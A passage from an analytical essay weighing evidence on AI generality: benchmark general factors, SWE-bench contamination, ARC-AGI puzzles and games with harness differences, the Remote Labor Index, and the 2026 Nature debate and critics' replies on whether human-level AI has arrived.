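The "fall" in the paper's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, is less certain. Using the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the factor's share dropped from 92 per cent in the earlier period to 77 per cent among models from April to September 2024, but each group had only seven models. The newest group, from late 2024 onwards, showed signs of a second factor that separates deep reasoning from broad recall, but its four models were too few for a statistical test.

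Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs, in which a model gains one skill at the expense of another. But removing the factor is close to subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. The remainders must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, so the average Krakauer found is not evidence of trade-offs, though they may exist.

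A strong general factor also doesn't mean that a machine has a wide range of abilities. Suppose that three models score 20, 40 and 60 per cent on knowledge, 30, 60 and 90 per cent on mathematics, and zero on long-term memory. The knowledge and mathematics scores are perfectly correlated, and the memory scores drop out of the calculation because they don't vary. The result is a perfect general factor, even though all three models fail completely on memory. Krakauer's five benchmarks don't test lasting memory, hearing or visual reasoning. His results show that models that do well on some academic and programming tests tend to do well on others, but their abilities overall could still be very uneven.

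### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychologists chose the tasks in IQ tests because they reveal differences among people, but the same task may measure something else in a machine. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, a person sees a grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out which one completes it. Almost everyone who takes the test can see the shapes, so the scores mainly reflect reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given the same puzzles as written descriptions. The picture version apparently measured how well the models interpret images more than how well they reason.

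The models reasoned better than their picture scores alone would show, but they could not yet use that reasoning on much of what they saw, a limit that the text scores alone would not show.

High scores can mislead as well. Repeating a list of numbers tests a person's working memory, but a language model can copy the list from its context window. People who respond quickly also tend to reason better, but a model's speed depends largely on the computers it runs on. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend rewording a test's questions, in case developers have trained the model on similar ones.

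Krakauer describes Ilić and Gignac's earlier analysis of 591 models, which also found a strong general factor. They preferred to call it general achievement, because the benchmarks seemed to reflect what models had learned more than how well they could reason about something new. A person's vocabulary score is evidence of both learning and reasoning ability, since people with similar schooling learn different amounts from it. Developers can give one model far more text than another, so what a model has learned is weaker evidence of how well it reasons than it would be for a person.

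Researchers also disagree about how to treat tools when judging a model's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for a model's reliance on a huge context window or a search engine to make up for poor memory. They argue that such workarounds create an illusion of generality and fail when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Krakauer thinks testing a model without its tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write. People also extend their memories with notebooks and libraries, and he regards intelligence as a property of the thinker and the tools together.

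Krakauer is right that a ban on tools would make the comparison unfair, unless people have to do without them too. But people who keep notebooks also learn from experience, while a model may have nothing but its notes to carry over between sessions. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving a person and a model the same files and tools for a job lasting several weeks, then comparing how much less help each one needs at the end than at the start.

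## How well do machines handle tasks they were not prepared for?

A model can do well at a familiar task because its training included the same question or thousands like it. Unfamiliar tasks rule out this explanation, so they are the clearest test of versatility.

Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers study their models' failures on it and collect or generate similar training data. Its questions and answers also spread across the internet and end up in the training text for later models, which researchers call contamination. Scores then keep rising, but they increasingly measure how well the models were prepared rather than how well they handle unfamiliar tasks.

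### A programming test that wore out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models can fix software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, each based on a real bug that programmers have since fixed. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works.

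In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI, which had published the benchmark in 2024, investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark itself. Its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. One problem's tests required a function called “get_annotation”, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Another problem's description covered one fault, but its tests checked for three.

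That makes about 82 flawed problems. A model that solved only the other 418 of the 500 would score 83.6 per cent, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly get.

OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from a later version of the software, which the tests required but the description didn't. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems, and Google's did so for one problem when given only its reference number.

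Faulty tests lower scores on SWE-bench Verified and contamination raises them, so the results are hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels it “Flawed”. By contrast, Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of tuning had inflated ImageNet scores. But language models train on much of the public internet, so they can encounter test answers without anyone intending it.

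### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet designed the ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) puzzles in 2019 to make this kind of preparation difficult. The first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 squares by 30. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every blue shape with a hole in it turns red. Most people would soon see this rule from the examples, even if they had never met it before.

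Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help. The puzzles require no language or general knowledge, only simple geometry and the assumptions about objects that infants seem to start with. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

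It took about five years for programs to do well on the first version of the puzzles. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of them by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answer immediately still do badly on the puzzles. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

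ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for a much shorter time. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3 per cent. By December, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 per cent in November.

The foundation believes that developers had by then trained their models on such puzzles, whether deliberately or not. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, most new puzzles will resemble at least one of the old ones. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. These are ARC's colour codes, which the foundation's instructions hadn't mentioned. Gemini's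 training data therefore evidently included ARC material, though this doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

Specialised programs can do well too. The foundation runs an annual contest for programs that must work offline, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, built the system with open-source AI, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal also mentions a network with just 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on a public version of the test. That is more than ten times o3's score from May 2025, although o3 could also write essays and debug programs. A narrow system can therefore score well on ARC-AGI-2, just as one can earn a good chess rating.

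### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In one game, clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

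Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later ones combine ideas from earlier levels. The designers avoid letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for “go”. They also check that the games differ from one another. Two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The foundation has published 25 games and keeps 110 secret, and deliberately made the secret games different in kind from the published ones.

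The score depends on how many actions the player needs, including those spent finding out how the game works. For each completed level, it is

level score = (human baseline ÷ machine's actions)².

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A machine that played as efficiently as people for three levels, struggled on the fourth and never finished the fifth might score as follows.

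| Level | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2/15 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3/15 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |
| Whole game | | | | | 46.7% |

In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation said it hoped this measure would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

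To set a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. It didn't select them for skill at puzzles, and it paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. For many games, six or more did. The baseline for each level excludes people who failed it, so on the hardest levels a machine is compared only with the more successful players. An average person would probably score well below 100.

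### Six months from under 1 per cent to 99.9

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, also scored below 1 per cent. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness that connected it to the games.

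| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's figure for the standard harness comes from results the foundation released in December, as reported by Faisal. An earlier report put it at 79 per cent. Either way, Fable does better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and slightly worse with its developer's own features.

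ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible reply and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the adapted harness replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

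Astra's results at different settings suggest that losing its reasoning was the main problem. OpenAI lets users choose how much the model reasons before it replies. Across six settings, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, but only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. On the standard harness, it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2 per cent) than on the lowest setting (17.5 per cent). One possible explanation is that without hidden reasoning it worked more things out in its visible reply, which it could still read on the next turn.

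### Whether the adapted harness is fair

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the 99.9 per cent. That would be a good objection if the harness contained hints about the games. Early experiments by the foundation show how much such hints can raise scores. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the published games, then tried these harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 on another. The foundation also released a harness that gets 100 per cent on every published game by replaying human moves. In both cases, some or all of the skill came from the people who built the harness or played the games.

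The adapted harness is different because its features weren't made for ARC and are available to any developer who uses the company's models. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such general settings as long as testers report them clearly, but rejects any harness designed for the benchmark. He acknowledges that different settings make it harder to compare companies.

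The adapted harness seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and would surely have done worse if they had forgotten it after every move. The standard harness is useful for testing how well a model decides what to write down for later. Models are still weaker at that, and it matters on long jobs, where it is impossible to keep every thought.

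With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer per level. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. Astra wrote compact notes on where things were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

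This weakens the claim that machines need far more experience than people to learn something new, because a model learned the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer attempts than the human players needed, without any change to its weights. However, the score counts moves but not thinking. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 secret games. The human players cost about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

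### How new the games were to the models

Developers can't see the secret games, but they have known the format since March 2026. They could train models on thousands of invented games in which the player has to discover the rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic did this, and ARC Prize credited the improvement to better reasoning.

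The results of cheaper models show that coping with one kind of new task doesn't guarantee coping with another. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 per cent, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 81.7 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 78.1. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Sonnet scored 72.4 per cent, Inkling 2.6 and Flash 5.8. The harness may account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Someone who took the ARC-AGI-2 scores as a measure of general adaptability would have expected the three models to do about equally well at the games.

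When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a full score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. It regards the result as real progress towards generalisation. But unlike starting a business or bringing up a child, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 that tests whether machines can come up with new ideas.

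### Familiar tasks with a small change

A simpler test for preparation is to slightly change a task that a model does well. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell did this with letter puzzles. For example, if “abcd” changes to “abce”, then “hijk” should change to “hijl”, because the last letter moves one place forward. If the puzzle comes with an alphabet in which L and M have swapped places, the answer becomes “hijm”, because M now follows K.

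Lewis and Mitchell gave such puzzles to people and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People did well with both the ordinary and the altered alphabets, but the models did much worse when the alphabet changed. This suggested that the models relied on having seen the usual letter order many times. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models may have understood the puzzles but had trouble counting places in an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 could solve the altered puzzles when they let it write and run code to do the counting.

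These results apply to models from 2024 and earlier, which didn't reason at length before answering. Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides more recent evidence of a similar weakness. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on ARC-AGI-3, but improved much less on Witness. In a puzzle with common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8.

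Ning says one would expect this result from training on games of a particular type, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. A single game is also weak evidence. But the result means that in July 2026 a leading model could still excel at a familiar kind of game and do worse than an older model when the rules fitted together in an unusual way. Astra's near-perfect score on secret ARC games suggests that models released since then may have overcome this weakness.

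### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work that people have sold. It collects 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files needed and a human professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9, and half of the projects cost $200 or more.

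Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it and whether it meets the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 per cent each for its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the score covers all 240 projects, successes rose from 6 to 99 in 13 months.

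Most of the projects still fail. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown by type for the 2026 models, so the best guide to which projects fail is the analysis of the 2025 failures. About 46 per cent of the work that Mazeika and colleagues examined was of poor quality, 36 per cent was incomplete and 18 per cent included corrupted files; some work had more than one of these problems. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one picture to the next. Systems did best at sound editing, simple images, reports and code for interactive charts.

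Many of the failures occurred because the systems couldn't check their work by looking at it or trying it out. This was a particular problem in architecture, game development and web development, where a mistake may be obvious on the screen but hard to find in the code. The index contains much more design, audio and video work than most tests of AI agents, so Fable 5.2 must have improved at some of these jobs to reach 41.3 per cent. The older results suggest that it probably still fails some projects that need several consistent views of the same object or repeated testing by hand.

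The human baseline is the work of many specialists, not one versatile person. Hardly anyone could design a building, animate a cartoon and mix a song to professional standard. An average adult would probably score close to zero without training, so 41.3 per cent represents a very wide range of skill by human standards. But people can learn a new trade over months or years, an ability the index doesn't measure.

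The index is better evidence of machines' breadth than of their ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. The test projects are private, which protects against memorised answers, but developers can train models on similar work. The evaluators also spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each comparison, which is enough to notice a corrupted file but perhaps not a subtle error in an engineering drawing. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest giving them more time.

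### What the speed of the gains means

Model scores rose from 3 to 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in about 18 months, and from under 1 to 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six. In March 2026, language models could not learn a new game by exploring it, but models released that autumn could. An old test result is therefore poor evidence of what current machines can't do, even when the test was hard and well designed.

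The scoring of these tests makes progress look more sudden than it was. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to machine actions, so a machine that needs five times as many actions as people scores only 4 per cent on a level. If it becomes five times as efficient, its score rises to 100. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for work that falls just short of what a client would accept. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues also compared AI systems directly with one another, and found that newer ones generally did better even though almost all of their projects failed. Much of the later rise in scores on the index may have come from similar steady improvement, which eventually brought many projects up to the client's standard.

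Fast progress on benchmarks also needn't mean equally fast progress at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He says that at OpenAI, the length of task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Two technology companies are a small and unusual sample, but his explanation is plausible. Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear result because testers have to mark them. An ARC game has a winning position, and a freelance project has a finished product to compare. Tutoring and managing a team are harder to mark, and the Remote Labor Index leaves both out.

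## Has human-level generality already arrived?

In February 2026, before most of these gains, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nature* that machines had already reached human-level generality. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* followed a year of discussion between a philosopher, a linguist and two data scientists at the University of California San Diego. Critics disputed almost every step of the argument. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia also concluded that machines had reached human-level generality, but they gave much less argument for it.

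### The argument in Nature

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. It needs breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth in each. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence and are the standard example of it.
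2. No person can do every cognitive task, and everyone makes mistakes, so a machine needn't be complete or perfect either. It also doesn't need a body, goals of its own or a mind that works like ours.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the same kind of evidence should count for machines.
4. Language models now supply that evidence, and more of it than we ask of any individual person.
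5. The best explanation is that the models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The Turing-test tier, the lowest, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans, which suggests that they were also poor at recognising people. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say that models have met the first two tiers, and that the third is unnecessary for human-level generality because so few people meet it.

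Models have since made progress on the third tier, at least in mathematics. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) describes a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model produced the proposed proof and that Astra formalised and verified it. In September 2026 the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. The society, an association of AGI researchers, cautions that no single system necessarily has all the abilities that several systems show between them.

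### Abilities that nearly everyone shares

Chen and colleagues are right that critics often ask more of machines than of people, but their point about gaps in individual people's abilities doesn't excuse every gap in a machine's. A lawyer may be unable to solve an equation and a mathematician unable to draft a contract, but both can remember what a colleague told them yesterday and get better at a job over several months. People differ in their specialised skills but share a large core of abilities. A machine that can't speak Welsh is like most people, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, an ability that almost every adult has.

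A commenter on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, defends language models by comparing them to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory. He says such deficits don't take away a person's general intelligence. That seems right, but someone with severe Korsakoff's can't do most jobs, because they forget what they were doing and what they have learned. We call them intelligent even though they don't meet the definition in the Nature article, which requires being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. So evidence that a machine is intelligent isn't always evidence that it meets that definition.

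The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a similar problem in Chen and colleagues' argument about bodies. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for physical abilities as bias in favour of humans. They imagine an alien who communicates only by radio, and say that people would call it intelligent. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but doubts that it would fit their definition.

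### How well they answer the standard objections

Since February, language models have proved theorems that no one had proved before. Critics often call these models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail at truly new problems. The models may still only be recombining patterns, but that evidently doesn't limit them to old problems.

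One objection is that models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this reply needs much more argument. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals when circumstances change and adapting to pursue them. An oracle would be very useful to a head teacher, but a head teacher also has to notice problems that nobody has asked about. Coding agents can now work through many steps without help, but a person typically still has to start them.

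Chen and colleagues give a weaker answer to the objection that models need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but if the rules changed every six months, the slow learner would never catch up, and versatility includes competence at tasks nobody prepared for. A better answer is that models can now learn some new tasks quickly within a session, as Astra did with the ARC-AGI-3 games.

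Chen and colleagues also point out that people have false memories and biases, so sometimes making things up shouldn't disqualify models. This is a fair point, but a commenter observes that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions they are less sure about, and suspects that a model's errors are much harder to predict. If so, the difficulty of knowing when to check a model's answers is a bigger problem than the number of mistakes it makes.

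### Doing well on tests and coping with the unexpected

The most substantial reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on a short response they published in Nature. They accept that behaviour matters but deny that models have shown the right kind. They take general intelligence to mean competence that holds up when the task, the surroundings or the goal changes, and argue that a collection of test scores can't establish that. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds could also sort photographs they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

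Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news outlets. The models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the researchers had explicitly flagged the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat this as a difference in underlying process. It is also a difference in performance, since rating news sources well includes knowing when to withhold judgement. The study is therefore a good reason to design better tests, but a weak objection to judging machines by results.

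Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so returns could be modest even if the machines are very capable. The two studies they cite on how much of people's jobs AI can do date from 2023.

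Results since February have weakened their case without refuting it. Astra's score on secret games is evidence that it can handle unfamiliar tasks, and the best models have become much better at freelance projects. But they still fail at most of those projects, and Astra scored only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of office procedures. The economist Basil Halperin gives an everyday example in Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). He asked GPT-5.6, which preceded Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

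Gary Marcus made some concessions when Astra came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called it impressive and was delighted that it wrote down explicit symbolic models of the games it played, a technique he had recommended for nearly a decade. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, and he suspected Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

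### Whether the same behaviour means the same thing

In a letter in Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that evidence of intelligence in a person is weaker evidence of it in a machine. Vannacci says that Chen and colleagues treat both people and models as black boxes and judge them by their outputs, when only people are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how minds produce behaviour, so we can explain it only by intelligence. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token. Vannacci considers that a sufficient explanation, and says AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully account for.

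It is hard to see how any computer could pass this test, because its program, data and hardware account for everything it does. A complete theory of the brain would also account for everything people do, and we wouldn't conclude from it that people had never been intelligent. Describing a system's mechanism and calling it intelligent are explanations at different levels, as in Marr's scheme, and needn't compete. Someone who understands every circuit in a calculator can still say that it is adding. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also leaves much about it unexplained. Leon Bergen, one of the linguists and data scientists behind the Nature article, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. No result since February bears on Vannacci's objection, which isn't about how well models perform.

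The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related but better argument on Daily Nous. Shoppers can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but a glance wouldn't be enough if they knew that people had spent years making convincing fakes. Similarly, he says, we should take into account that engineers built language models to produce human-like text. This is a good reason to test a model more widely than a person who gives the same answers. Maudlin goes further, saying that no output could establish intelligence by itself, because an enormous look-up table could produce the same output without being intelligent. He considers it irrelevant that such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe, but this matters a good deal for predicting how actual machines will handle their next task.

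### Whether imitation could be enough

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects both the definition that Chen and colleagues start from and their inference to the best explanation. He thinks the definition is circular if a "cognitive" task means one that requires intelligence. He also calls it too broad, since an imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, just as fool's gold satisfies the definition "a yellowish metal". On his account, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, and people can do mathematics and use language because they have this capacity.

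Feser argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence. He compares them to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. Nobody weighs the evidence that the two perform real magic, because we know their methods can only produce illusions.

Listing the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, is a simple way to answer the charge of circularity. The comparison with magic fails because a magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, while a machine that appears to prove a theorem produces a proof that mathematicians can check and use. Feser may still be right that machines lack intelligence in his sense, but if versatility means competence across many kinds of task, a machine could have it without meeting his definition. He does say that models make errors where the form and meaning of words diverge, but adds that fixing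 these errors would only make the simulation more convincing. Since even perfect performance wouldn't affect his position, the results since February don't either.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the strongest denial, arguing that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling kinds of systems that mathematics can't adequately model. This would be a serious obstacle if engineers had to reproduce the human mind, but Chen and colleagues deny that a machine must work as people do. Language models have already acquired many abilities without anyone first writing a mathematical theory of the brain.

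### What Brockman and Huang announced

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words “Welcome to the AGI era”. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that he also said AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

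Brockman and Huang had both been more specific that spring. R&D World reports that Brockman thought he was “70 to 80% there” and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang had already declared in March that AGI had arrived, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a billion-dollar app, even if the app soon faded. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

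Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra, so Huang has an obvious interest in the claim. Brockman could have applied OpenAI's own definition. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), cites the company's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra doesn't seem to meet that standard, since it completed only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index acceptably, and the index covers only remote work. Wu also reports that shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an extremely vague term and nearly dismissed it as irrelevant marketing.

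### Two AGI pioneers respond

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, was not persuaded. He told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. He had also been unconvinced by an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, though in 2025 he called it a remarkable technical achievement and used it for jobs such as formatting research papers, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*.

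Taken literally, Goertzel's first remark is almost a concession, because a machine that could do everything an experienced scientist can do at a computer would be well above the human average. His point about creativity is a better objection. Models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but people posed the problem in most of the published cases, and coming up with a new field of study is a different ability.

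Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, objects to how much data the models use. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet. It would be more compact than people and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason better. People don't meet this standard either, so a machine could fail it and still match them across most tasks. Bach seems to be describing an ideal intelligence rather than a human-level one.

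### Moving the goalposts and lowering the bar

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Musser writes that researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after every advance, but that AI companies are now trying to erase it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the bar, because the term AGI originally implied adaptability and transfer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are partly right, since the goal in Goertzel's book was systems that could learn to solve unforeseen problems. But Legg later defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is close to the definition Chen and colleagues use in their Nature article, so they chose the easier of two established definitions.

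In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts in the other direction. Marcus's reply to Huang referred to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Forrester says several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI.

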